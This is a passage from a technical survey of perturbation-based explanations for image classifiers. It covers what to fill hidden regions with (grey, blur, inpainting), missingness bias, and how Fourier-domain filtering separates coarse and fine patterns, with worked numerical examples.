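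ConvNeXt-T falls among the transformers, which suggests that convolution itself is not the cause. Jiang and colleagues trained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T to test other explanations. Restricting how much of the image each processing step covers reduced the number in the last column by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals across channels, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately, had a larger effect, reducing the number from 3,090 to 673 for the ConvNeXt variant and from 4,276 to 943 for the Swin variant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few very strong channels dominate the prediction under batch normalisation, so losing the patches that activate them does more damage. Because the comparison changes one component of otherwise matching networks, it is much stronger evidence of the cause than the differences between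 the families.

These results also affect how to interpret LIME. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier test that removed a random half of the regions in each picture. The transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet50 classified only 0.1% correctly. LIME's copies also hide about half of the superpixels. Filling them with their mean colour may do less damage than the removal in that test, but with a network like ResNet50, many copies could still score near zero, which would give the linear fit little information about which superpixels matter.

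Regions that matter to one network may not be enough for another. Jiang and colleagues made a heat map with one network, then showed a second network only the highest-ranked areas of the image. Areas chosen with older convolutional networks worked well for all the other networks, but areas chosen with ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. They conclude that the older networks rely on fewer features, most of which the newer ones also use.

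The sizes of the sufficient sets depend partly on the blur that covers the remaining patches. When plain grey covers them instead, Swin-T's minimal sufficient sets shrink to 7.0 patches on average and ResNet50's grow to 7.7, so Swin-T's are no longer the larger ones. Swin-T still has far more reduced sets that keep half the probability, 1,374 against ResNet50's 234.

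## What to put in place of a hidden region

An image has a value at every position, so a region can't be absent from it. To hide a region, an experimenter must write something else there, and the classifier responds to the new content as well as to the loss of the old. Let $x$ be the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the version with one region overwritten, and $g$ the score that the rest of the image would get on its own. The measured effect then has two parts:

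$$f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x}) = \underbrace{[f_y(x) - g]}_{\text{loss of the old content}} + \underbrace{[g - f_y(\tilde{x})]}_{\text{arrival of the new}}$$

The experimenter wants the first part but can measure only the sum, because most classifiers need a complete image and so never output $g$.

The fill used to hide a region can itself substantially lower the predicted probability. Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* describes a photograph of a freight car that ResNet50 classified correctly with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out the background but not the car lowered it to 0.003. Filling the same background areas with realistic scenery lowered it less, so at least part of the drop came from the grey.

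### The off-distribution argument

The usual objection to simple fills runs as follows:

1. An image with an overwritten region is off-distribution.
2. A classifier's output on such images is unpredictable, because nothing in training constrained it.
3. A change in the output therefore need not measure the importance of the region.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) draw the stronger conclusion that any explanation based on such images is unsatisfactory.

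Whether the first premise holds depends on the fill. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how far LIME's altered copies lie from real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the internal activations that two sets of images produce in a network. The distance was 30.5 when they filled superpixels with their mean colour, 6.7 with LaMa, a recent inpainter (a network that paints missing parts of a picture), and 56.5 with DeepFill, an older one. A generated fill can therefore be further from the data than a flat colour. LaMa's low distance is also ambiguous, because the altered copies came from the same photographs that served as the reference, so a fill that restored the original would score well too.

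Even the best fills leave traces. *End4* (2025) presents a detector that can tell photographs with diffusion-generated fills from untouched ones. Five other detectors barely could, so the traces are faint and an ordinary classifier may not respond to them.

The main evidence for the second premise comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). Jain, Salman and colleagues divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel patches and removed the patches step by step, either at random or in order of importance. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. With half of each image gone, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its new predictions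 had little to do with the original class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion *missingness bias*.

Agarwal and Nguyen found the same pattern in LIME's copies. Across 100,000 copies of 200 photographs with greyed-out superpixels, a ResNet50 assigned about 20.5% to three of its thousand classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). The network treats the pattern of flat patches as evidence, so its errors predictably favour certain classes.

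The vision transformer that Jain and colleagues tested, ViT-S, mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. But the comparison with ResNet50 changed both the model and the method of removing patches (the transformer's method is described below). They therefore also tested the transformer with patches painted black, and it still showed much less bias than ResNet50. Transformers can also show this bias, however. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but predicted "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible.

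Unfamiliar images don't always cause a model to fail. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, cut seals out of 44 drone photographs and pasted them onto 15 generated backgrounds. Their detector, a network that locates seals in a picture, missed them in only 42 of the 660 composites. It almost never missed a seal in an office or a city. Most of the misses were on beaches, rocks and snow, where a seal is more plausible. This model's errors apparently depended on whether the new content resembled or obscured a seal, not on how strange the scene was.

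If a grey fill lowered every score by the same amount, it would not change the ranking of regions. Jain and colleagues tested this by running LIME with eight fill colours. For ResNet50, the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random selections would, so the fill's effect clearly varies from region to region.

Another test measured how quickly the predictions changed as the top-ranked regions were removed. For ResNet50, LIME's explanations did no better than random ones. Because this test also used black patches and had the same bias, the result doesn't prove the explanations were worthless.

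### Correcting the output instead

If the distortion has a consistent direction, it may be possible to subtract it. Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean images ($p_c$) and on masked ones ($q_c$):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. MCal leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a linear correction, $Wz + b$, to its raw scores $z$, so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the clean one. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias about as well as retraining the model, and sometimes better.

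The measure is weak, however, because a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would also have a bias of zero. The correction also learns to predict "tumour" for scans in which the black patches cover the tumour, which is wrong if the aim is to find out whether the prediction depends on the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues report more relevant evidence from brain scans, where the regions LIME ranked highest were better at preserving the prediction on their own with the correction than without it.

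### Black, grey and the average colour

Filling a region with a flat colour tests what the model would predict if that region were a uniform patch of the colour. The test fails when the fill is close to the original colour. Suppose an image shows a black cat on snow, and on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 the fur is 0.05 and the snow is 0.90. A black fill changes the cat's pixels by 0.05 and the snow's by 0.90, so in a linear model that gives every pixel the same weight, a patch of snow would seem 18 times as important as a patch of cat. A white fill would change the cat by 0.95 and the snow by 0.10, making the cat patch seem 9.5 times as important as the snow. Even a fill that contrasts with the fur leaves a cat-shaped silhouette if the hidden region follows the cat's outline.

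Some brain scans present the same problem because they already contain black patches. Blacking out these patches leaves the image unchanged, so the test can't show whether the model relies on them.

One reason to use grey is that most networks subtract the average colour of the training data from their input. For ImageNet that average is grey, so a grey pixel enters the network as zero. But Jain and colleagues point out that zero isn't neutral when only part of the image has that value or when the network adds constants to its signals. They repeated their experiment with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and found much the same bias as with black.

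Choosing the fill colour from the image doesn't solve the problem either. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills, including the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels and the median colour at the image's border. In a photograph the network classified as "band-aid", none of the eight led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important region.

### Blur

Blurring a region tests whether the model needs the region's fine detail. Broad colours and shapes remain, so blurring tends to understate the region's importance. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, and the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias with blur than with flat colours, but they could still roughly identify the contents of fully blurred images by eye.

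Agarwal and Nguyen also compared fills directly. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, covered the bird with each of four fills, and ran the classifier Inception-v3 on the resulting images.

| Content in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
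| Random noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that inpainting removes the evidence more effectively than blur or grey. They describe blurred and greyed-out images as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, but this is true only for blur; for grey the ratio is 1.5. Low accuracy isn't proof of a clean removal. With noise, the bird's outline is still visible, yet accuracy is lowest, probably because the noise is itself a strong distraction. The 8.9% for generated backgrounds could come from real clues in the habitat or from traces of the bird at the edges of the mask.

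### Content from other images

Another option is to fill the region with the same area from other photographs, as in the random-donor definition of the Shapley value, and average the scores. This compares the region with what usually appears in that position, so the result doesn't depend on a single arbitrary colour.

Filling the hidden region with a patch from another image leaves visible seams, and the patch may add evidence of its own. If a patch from a portrait of a dog replaces part of a boat, the score for "boat" may fall because the network now detects a dog. Averaging over patches from many images reduces the influence of any one patch, but it doesn't cancel the effect of the seams, because every composite has them.

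### Generated fills

A generated fill takes the surroundings into account. Chang and colleagues start from a definition of the missing quantity $g$. If $x_r$ is the content of the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image, then

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\bigr]$$

This is the conditional expectation from the discussion of Shapley values, here an average over the plausible contents of the hidden region. An inpainter supplies approximate samples of $x_r$. FIDO, a method by Chang and colleagues, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the class score when a generator fills in the rest.

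Six fills were compared on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the important pixels fails to match a box a person drew around the object. The Saliency Metric is computed by cropping the image to the important pixels, and it improves when the crop is small and the network still classifies it confidently. Lower values are better for both measures.

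| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a generative network) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual attention network (a stronger generator) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator gave the best result on one measure and the worst on the other. Chang and colleagues argue that a hand-drawn box around a whole object is a poor standard for a map that picks out only the most informative parts. That is fair, but the Saliency Metric favours compact maps and doesn't directly test whether the network uses the chosen pixels in the full picture. A simpler test supports generated fills more clearly. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, which should leave the object recognisable. The correct class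 kept a much higher probability when the two generative networks filled in the missing pixels than when the fill was mean colour, blur or noise.

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced LIME's grey fill with an inpainter and changed nothing else. On ImageNet, localisation error fell from 28.05% to 26.55% and the area under the deletion curve fell from 0.136 to 0.117, while the Saliency Metric hardly changed. These gains are modest, and the deletion test itself overwrites pixels with a constant value, which is the kind of edit the inpainter was meant to avoid. Explanations also varied less between random batches of copies. Grey-filled copies often scored near zero whichever region was hidden, while the scores of inpainted copies dropped mainly when an informative part, such as a dog's eye, was removed.

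Lindl and colleagues (2026) got a conflicting result on stability, finding that inpainting made LIME less stable. They ran each method ten times on 100 images and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, LIME with LaMa 0.852 and LIME with DeepFill 0.723. The two studies used different classifiers and measures, so their results may both be right. Lindl and colleagues suggest a convincing reason for the instability. An inpainter's fill for one superpixel depends on which others are missing, so "superpixel 12 hidden" means something different in each copy. LaMa did improve the average Saliency Metric, from −1.63 to −1.82, but that gain is small compared with the variation between images. LaMa also roughly tripled the computing time, from about 4 to 12 seconds per explanation.

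### When the generator restores the evidence

The most serious objection to realistic fills is that inpainters may paint back the evidence the experimenter removed, because they are trained to predict what belongs in a gap. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight-car example, the inpainter completed the car when the square covered only part of it. In a subtler case, Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, but the superpixels left thin slivers of fruit at the edges, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from the slivers.

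They widen the mask by a few pixels to cover the slivers too. LaMa then painted plausible background in place of the rose hips. However, a wider mask also removes part of the neighbouring regions, and the best average result on the Saliency Metric came from widening by 3 pixels, not 8. Widening also can't help when the rest of the scene reveals what is missing.

Inpainting can hide a classifier's reliance on a region if it restores what was masked. Suppose a classifier responds only to the front wheel of a bicycle. An experimenter masks that wheel, and the inpainter fills in a new one based on the frame. The score stays the same, so the experiment assigns zero importance to the only region the classifier uses. By the definition of Chang and colleagues, the effect should be zero when the surroundings determine the region's content, because the region then adds no information. That result is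 correct as a measure of information, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the region.

A better approach is to tell the generator what to paint. Diffusion inpainters, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, can follow a written prompt. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used one to replace seals with ice or water, and their detector found nothing in 36 of the 44 edited photographs. They conclude that the detector relies on the seals' body shape, but the edit removed shape, colour and texture together, so the experiment supports only the claim that the detector needs the seal. They report no comparison with grey or blurred fills, so it is unclear how much the realism contributed to the result. Some visually similar fills had opposite effects. When they replaced one seal with a boat, one version gave no detection and another gave a detection with confidence 0.45.

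Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, prompt the generator with the name of the class that the network ranked second. They fill between 10% and 50% of the image, starting with the patches that a pixel map marks as most important, and count a success only if the prediction changes to that second class, so a change to "jigsaw puzzle" no longer counts as evidence for the map. Unlike deletion, this experiment tests whether new evidence in these places can replace the old. They stop at 50% because above that the generator often adds a second object instead.

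They tested the method by comparing the scores of real pixel maps with those of random ones. A larger gap is better, because a fill that does damage wherever it is placed gives both kinds of map similar scores.

| Network | Deleted pixels | Mean colour | Prompted inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| VGG | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| AlexNet | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

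Inpainting did much better on the three convolutional networks. On the transformer, mean colour did almost as well, which Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that transformers tolerate unfamiliar images better. But deleted pixels had a low value on the same transformer, which suggests that this tolerance depends on the fill. Part of inpainting's advantage may come from the generator, which has trouble painting a recognisable object into scattered gaps. Random maps would then score badly for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

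Sampling several fills shows how much a result depends on any one of them. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses a language model to generate up to five scenarios for the missing part from the masked image, then an image generator to paint the sampled ones. This makes the fills more varied, but they can still restore what was hidden because the surroundings may reveal the class.

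A generated fill should be least likely to recreate the hidden content when the surroundings give no clue to it. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses diffusion fills to look for backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker has taught a model to associate with a chosen class. The method fills one segment at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. Since a trigger usually has nothing to do with the scene, the diffusion model is unlikely to paint it back.

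### Removing patches without a fill

Vision transformers can avoid the need to choose a fill. A transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete the tokens of the hidden patches after this first step and pass on the rest with their positions unchanged. This comes close to measuring $g$ directly, and they used it to get the transformer's good results in their main experiment. Retraining the transformer on images with missing tokens barely changed its behaviour, which suggests that it could already handle the gaps.

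The method needs access to the network's internals and doesn't work for convolutional networks, whose filters need a complete grid of pixels. The hidden region's borders are also coarse, because the method removes a whole patch if a superpixel covers any part of it. The positions of the missing tokens could still reveal an object's outline.

With any other classifier, the experimenter can at least estimate a fill's own effect on the score by covering random areas of the same size with it. Repeating the test with fills that fail in different ways also helps. Blur usually leaves some of the evidence in place, so a large fall in the score under blur suggests that the region matters. A fall that appears under grey but not under blur or a generated background may come from the grey patch itself.

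## How the Fourier transform separates coarse and fine patterns

Hiding a region can show where the evidence for a prediction lies, but some patterns spread across much of the image. The grain of a cow's coat repeats over the whole animal, and the shading from dark ground to bright sky spans the whole scene. The Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, which lets an experimenter weaken detail of one scale everywhere, without choosing a region to hide or a colour to cover it with.

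### The formula

Take a greyscale picture of $H$ rows and $W$ columns, with brightness $x(h,w)$ in row $h$ and column $w$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes a coefficient for every pair of whole numbers $u$ (from 0 to $H-1$) and $v$ (from 0 to $W-1$):

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} x(h,w)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{uh}{H} + \frac{vw}{W}\right)}$$

The exponential is a compact way to write a wave, since $e^{-i\theta} = \cos\theta - i\sin\theta$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. The wave for $(u,v)$ completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right. The formula multiplies each pixel by the wave's value at that position and adds up the products. If the brightness rises and falls in step with the wave, the products reinforce one another and the coefficient is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel. A colour picture needs three transforms,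 one each for red, green and blue.

The inverse transform adds the waves up again to restore the picture:

$$x(h,w) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i\left(\frac{uh}{H} + \frac{vw}{W}\right)}$$

Some papers, including *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022), divide by $HW$ in the first formula instead, which only rescales the coefficients.

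The numbers $u$ and $v$ are spatial frequencies in cycles per image. Values above half the picture's size stand for negative frequencies. In a picture 224 pixels wide, $v = 223$ gives the same pixel values as $v = -1$, which is one cycle in the opposite direction. The finest horizontal wave alternates at every pixel and has 112 cycles. For a square picture, the overall frequency of a wave is $r = \sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$.

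De Mijolla and colleagues measure frequency in cycles per pixel instead, from 0 for a uniform picture to 1/2 for one cycle every two pixels. Resizing a picture changes its frequencies in cycles per pixel but not in cycles per image. A fence with 20 evenly spaced posts across the picture has 20 cycles per image at any resolution, but 0.09 cycles per pixel at a width of 224 pixels and 0.04 at a width of 448.

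Each coefficient is a complex number, $F(u,v) = A e^{i\varphi}$. The amplitude $A$ is the strength of the wave, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests fall.

### A row of eight pixels

A single row of pixels is enough to see how this works. Take the stripes 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3. In one dimension, the coefficients are

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{7} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/8}$$

For $k = 0$ the wave is constant, so $X_0$ is the sum of the pixels, which is 32, eight times their mean. For $k = 4$ the wave alternates between 1 and −1, so $X_4 = 5 - 3 + 5 - 3 + 5 - 3 + 5 - 3 = 8$. The other six coefficients are zero. The inverse transform recovers the pixels as $x_n = \tfrac{1}{8}\bigl(32 + 8(-1)^n\bigr)$, which is a mean of 4 plus stripes of height 1.

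Setting $X_4$ to zero changes every pixel by 1 and leaves a uniform row of 4s, which removes the whole pattern. Hiding the third pixel with the mean grey gives 5, 3, 4, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, and the stripes are still visible. Changing one pixel alters every wave a little, so $X_4$ falls only from 8 to 7, $X_0$ falls to 31, and the six coefficients that were zero now have amplitude 1.

Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5. Now $X_4 = -8$, so the amplitude is the same as before but the phase differs by half a turn. Amplitudes therefore measure how strongly a picture is striped at each scale, but not where the stripes are.

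### Why coefficients come in pairs

Most waves in an image need two coefficients, $F(u,v)$ and $F(-u,-v)$. Because brightness is a real number, the two are complex conjugates, with equal amplitudes and opposite phases. An edit must preserve this relationship to keep the brightness values real.

The row 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, for instance, has $X_0 = 32$ and a pair, $X_2 = X_6 = 4$. If an experimenter deletes only $X_2$, the second pixel becomes $4 - 0.5i$, which no screen or classifier can use. Software that silently drops the imaginary parts returns 4.5, 4, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 4. The wave is still there at half its strength, although the experimenter believes it is gone. Deleting both coefficients leaves a uniform row. (The coefficients $X_0$ and $X_4$ in the first example are their own partners.)

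### Editing the spectrum

The simplest edits multiply the coefficients by a mask and transform back. Lin and colleagues use a circular mask centred on frequency zero:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal{F}(x) \odot M\bigr), \qquad M_{\text{low}}(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the transform and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The high-pass mask is $1 - M_{\text{low}}$, so the two filtered pictures add up to the original. A circular mask keeps or removes both members of each pair together. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, a low-pass mask of radius 8 keeps 197 of the 1,024 coefficients. A high-pass mask of radius 16 keeps only diagonal waves, because no horizontal or vertical wave in such a picture has more than 16 cycles.

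| Edit | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass mask | Mean brightness, broad forms, gradual shading | Fine detail and the sharpness of edges |
| High-pass mask | Fine detail, thin lines along edges | Mean brightness and broad areas of light and dark |
| Band-stop mask | Everything coarser or finer than the band | Detail at the band's own scale |
| Noise added to a band | All other bands, and the original waves underneath the noise | The legibility of detail in the band |
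| Phase scrambling | Mean brightness and the amplitude of every wave | The positions of edges and objects |
| Amplitude swap | The phases of one picture, and so most of its edges | That picture's own balance of coarse and fine contrast |

In the terms used earlier for regions, a band-stop mask performs a deletion, and a band-pass mask, which keeps one band and the mean, performs an insertion. None of these masks separates shape from texture, because a sharp outline contains waves of every frequency.

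To add noise to a band, the experimenter filters a random picture with the band's mask, scales it to a chosen strength and adds it to the photograph. The noise may strengthen the original pattern instead of hiding it. For example, adding 8 to $X_4$ in the striped row gives 6, 2, 6, 2, 6, 2, 6, 2, while adding −8 removes the stripes. The experimenter therefore has to average the results over many random pictures. An advantage over masking is that the experimenter can use the same strength of noise in every band.

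Phase scrambling adds a random angle to the phase of each coefficient and the opposite angle to its partner. The mean stays the same, and using the same angles for red, green and blue preserves the relations between the colours. For example, the row 12, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 has one bright pixel, with $X_0 = 40$ and every other coefficient equal to 8. Shifting the phases of only $X_2$ and $X_6$ by half a turn produces 8, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4. The mean, the overall contrast and every amplitude are unchanged, but the bright pixel is replaced by three weaker ones and a black one. A picture with fully scrambled phases looks like cloudy noise. If a classifier still recognises it, the amplitudes alone contain enough evidence.

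An amplitude swap combines the amplitudes of picture A with the phases of picture B. To a person, the composite usually looks like a degraded version of B, because edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, and the phases control that alignment. If A shows an elephant and B a cat, the predicted class indicates whether amplitude or phase had more influence on the classifier. The result applies only to that pair of pictures, since some pictures have more distinctive amplitudes than others.

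### Ringing

A mask that changes abruptly from 1 to 0 produces ripples beside every sharp edge. Take a row with a dark half and a bright half, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, and keep only the mean and the slowest wave ($X_0$, $X_1$ and $X_7$). The result is

3.0, 1.6, 1.6, 3.0, 5.0, 6.4, 6.4, 5.0.

The flat halves now bend, and some pixels are darker than 2 or brighter than 6, which none were in the original row. In a longer row, ripples continue on both sides of the edge and fade with distance. A classifier may respond to them as if they were texture. *LPF-Defense* shows the same effect in three-dimensional point clouds, where a hard cut-off bent the flat faces of cubes. A Gaussian filter, which fades out gradually, left the faces flat. It can't overshoot because it replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

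The first pixel in the example rises to 3.0 because the Fourier transform treats a picture as if it repeated endlessly, which places the first pixel next to the last, bright one. In a landscape photograph, the transform treats the sky at the top as adjacent to the ground at the bottom, so filtering mixes them along the border. Extending the picture with a mirror image of itself before filtering reduces this mixing.

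A gradual filter has its own cost, which is leakage. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, compared a hard mask and a Gaussian filter with a compromise between them, the Butterworth filter. Its low-pass weight is

$$M(r) = \frac{1}{1 + (r/r_0)^{2n}}$$

where a larger order $n$ makes the cut-off sharper. The table gives the weights of the corresponding high-pass filters, calculated from the formulas. Ideally, the first two columns would be 0 and the last would be 1.

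| High-pass filter | Weight at ¼ of the cut-off | Weight at ½ of the cut-off | Weight at twice the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Butterworth, order 6 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Butterworth, order 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.94 |

Perfetto and colleagues briefly showed people filtered photographs of six kinds of scene, including beaches and offices, and asked them for the category. With hard masks, people did better on the low-pass pictures. With Gaussian filters, they did better on the high-pass pictures, probably because some coarse content had leaked through. Neither Butterworth filter produced a clear difference. The photographs and cut-offs were the same throughout, so changing only the shape of the filter reversed the conclusion. The observers were human, but the same error can occur in an experiment on a classifier, because leaked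 content also enters the network. Perfetto and colleagues recommend the Butterworth filter of order 2.

Filtering can also cause errors by pushing pixel values outside the valid range. A high-pass mask removes the mean, so the striped row becomes 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the experimenter has to add a mean back before showing it to a classifier. If some values are still too dark or too bright, cutting them off at black or white adds new waves, possibly in the band that the filter emptied.

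### Equal bands, unequal energy

The energy of a picture is the sum of its squared pixel values. Parseval's theorem states that the coefficients give the same total:

$$\sum_n x_n^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |X_k|^2$$

For the striped row, the left side is $4 \times 25 + 4 \times 9 = 136$. On the right, the mean contributes $32^2/8 = 128$ and the stripes contribute $8^2/8 = 8$. The mean therefore accounts for 94% of the energy, although the stripes are the only pattern in the row.

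Even without the mean, photographs have much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. A common approximation is that the energy of a wave falls with the square of its frequency. The number of waves at frequency $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, so the energy between frequencies $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

$$\int_a^b \frac{1}{r^2}\, r\, dr = \ln\frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose an experimenter divides the range from 1 to 112 cycles into four bands of about equal width. The lowest band, from 1 to 28, holds about 71% of the energy, and the highest, from 84 to 112, holds about 6%. Deleting the lowest band changes the picture much more than deleting the highest, so a larger fall in the score doesn't show that the classifier is especially sensitive to low frequencies. Bands that double in frequency, such as 14 to 28, 28 to 56 and 56 to 112, hold equal energy under this approximation. Real pictures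 deviate from it, so it is safer to measure the energy around each circle of the spectrum, as Lin and colleagues do, before choosing the bands.

In another experiment by Perfetto and colleagues, 21 people categorised scenes that contained either only frequencies below 39 cycles per image or only those above 232. When the researchers left the contrast as it was after filtering, people were right on 48.6% of the low-frequency scenes and 17.3% of the high-frequency ones. Guessing would give 16.7%. When the researchers gave all versions the same mean and standard deviation of brightness, the figures were 52.3% and 53.9%, so the apparent advantage of low frequencies came from their higher contrast.

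Perfetto and colleagues conclude that equalising contrast is essential for isolating the role of frequency. For a classifier, whether to equalise depends on the question. Amplifying the high frequencies tests whether the model can use fine detail when it is strong, but could exaggerate how much the model relies on that detail in the pictures it actually receives, where it is faint. An experimenter who keeps the natural contrast should report how much energy each edit removed.

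### Every wave covers the whole picture

In the first example, one coefficient matched the stripes exactly because they ran the full length of the row. Patterns in photographs usually stop somewhere. The row 5, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 has stripes on the left and none on the right, and its stripe coefficient $X_4$ is 4. Setting that to zero gives

4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5, 4.5.

The stripes on the left are half as strong, and equally strong stripes have appeared on the right. Other coefficients, which confined the pattern to the left half of the original row, now produce stripes on both sides. Deleting the main frequency of a fence could likewise leave part of the fence visible and add faint ripples to the sky above it. Because the experiment tests the frequency across the whole picture, attributing a change in the score to the fence requires a second experiment that edits only that region.

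### Is removal cleaner in the Fourier domain?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, argue that working with frequencies avoids the problem of what to put in place of a hidden region. No pixel value means "absent", but setting a wave's power to zero removes it from the sum and leaves the other waves unchanged. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, go further and say that blackening a pixel adds a new pulse to the signal, while zeroing a wave's coefficient removes something from it.

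They are right that the experimenter doesn't have to choose a fill colour. But deleting a wave is mathematically more like deleting a pixel than it seems. A picture is also a sum of single-pixel pictures, and setting one pixel to zero removes exactly one term from that sum and leaves the other pixels unchanged. That change spreads over all frequencies, just as deleting a wave changes pixels across the whole picture, as the new stripes in the half-striped row show. The effect of deleting a wave on the prediction can also depend on the other waves, because a neural network's output isn't a sum of independent responses to each wave.

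Liu and colleagues (2024) also offer experimental evidence, using a method called Fast Fourier Correlation. It adjusts the picture in a few gradient steps that reduce the network's loss, then compares each coefficient before ($F$) and after ($F'$). The importance score works out as

$$2\,|F'|\cos(\varphi' - \varphi) - |F|$$

so waves that the steps strengthen without moving rank highly. They then ran the deletion test from both ends of the ranking and measured the gap between the two confidence curves. A larger gap means a better ranking. For a ResNet-18 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the gap was 6.59, against 2.87 for the best method that ranks and blackens pixels.

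This comparison doesn't establish that the deletions were cleaner. Liu and colleagues matched the number of pixels and coefficients they deleted, but not the energy. A few coefficients hold most of a photograph's energy, so deleting the top tenth of them does far more damage than blackening a tenth of the pixels. In the striped row, one of the eight coefficients holds the whole pattern, while one of the eight pixels holds only a small part of it. Ranking coefficients by energy, without using the network, produced a gap of 6.34, nearly as large as that of the full method. The formula helps explain this result, because a wave that the gradient steps leave unchanged gets a score equal to its amplitude, so strong waves tend to score higher.

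A more basic objection is that filtered pictures can be off-distribution too. Photographs have some energy at every scale, so one with an empty band is unlike anything in ordinary training data. Low-pass pictures are probably the least strange, since out-of-focus photographs exist, which would fit Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that blur caused less missingness bias than flat colours. High-pass pictures show pairs of light and dark lines on grey. Perfetto and colleagues describe them as alien, rather like photographic negatives. When they redrew the lines as dark marks on a light background, people's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 57.4%. This suggests that unfamiliarity itself had been hurting recognition, although the redrawing may also have reintroduced some low frequencies.

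Liu and colleagues found that deleting low-ranked waves raised the network's confidence in the original class, and they interpret those waves as noise that had interfered with its prediction. But confidence in some other classes also rose. This could be because the deletion removed distracting detail or because the edited picture was strange, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

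De Mijolla and colleagues replace the missing coefficients with those from another picture. This leaves no band empty, but the new waves don't line up with the edges in the rest of the picture, so the composite may still look unnatural to a classifier.

As a useful control, the experimenter can remove the same amount of energy from randomly chosen waves outside the band. If the score falls just as far, the result isn't specific to the band. The lowest band often holds more energy than all the others together, so the control can't match its complete removal. In that case, the experimenter can reduce the amplitudes in that band by a fixed fraction, chosen so that both edits remove equal energy.

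## Which spatial frequencies a prediction depends on

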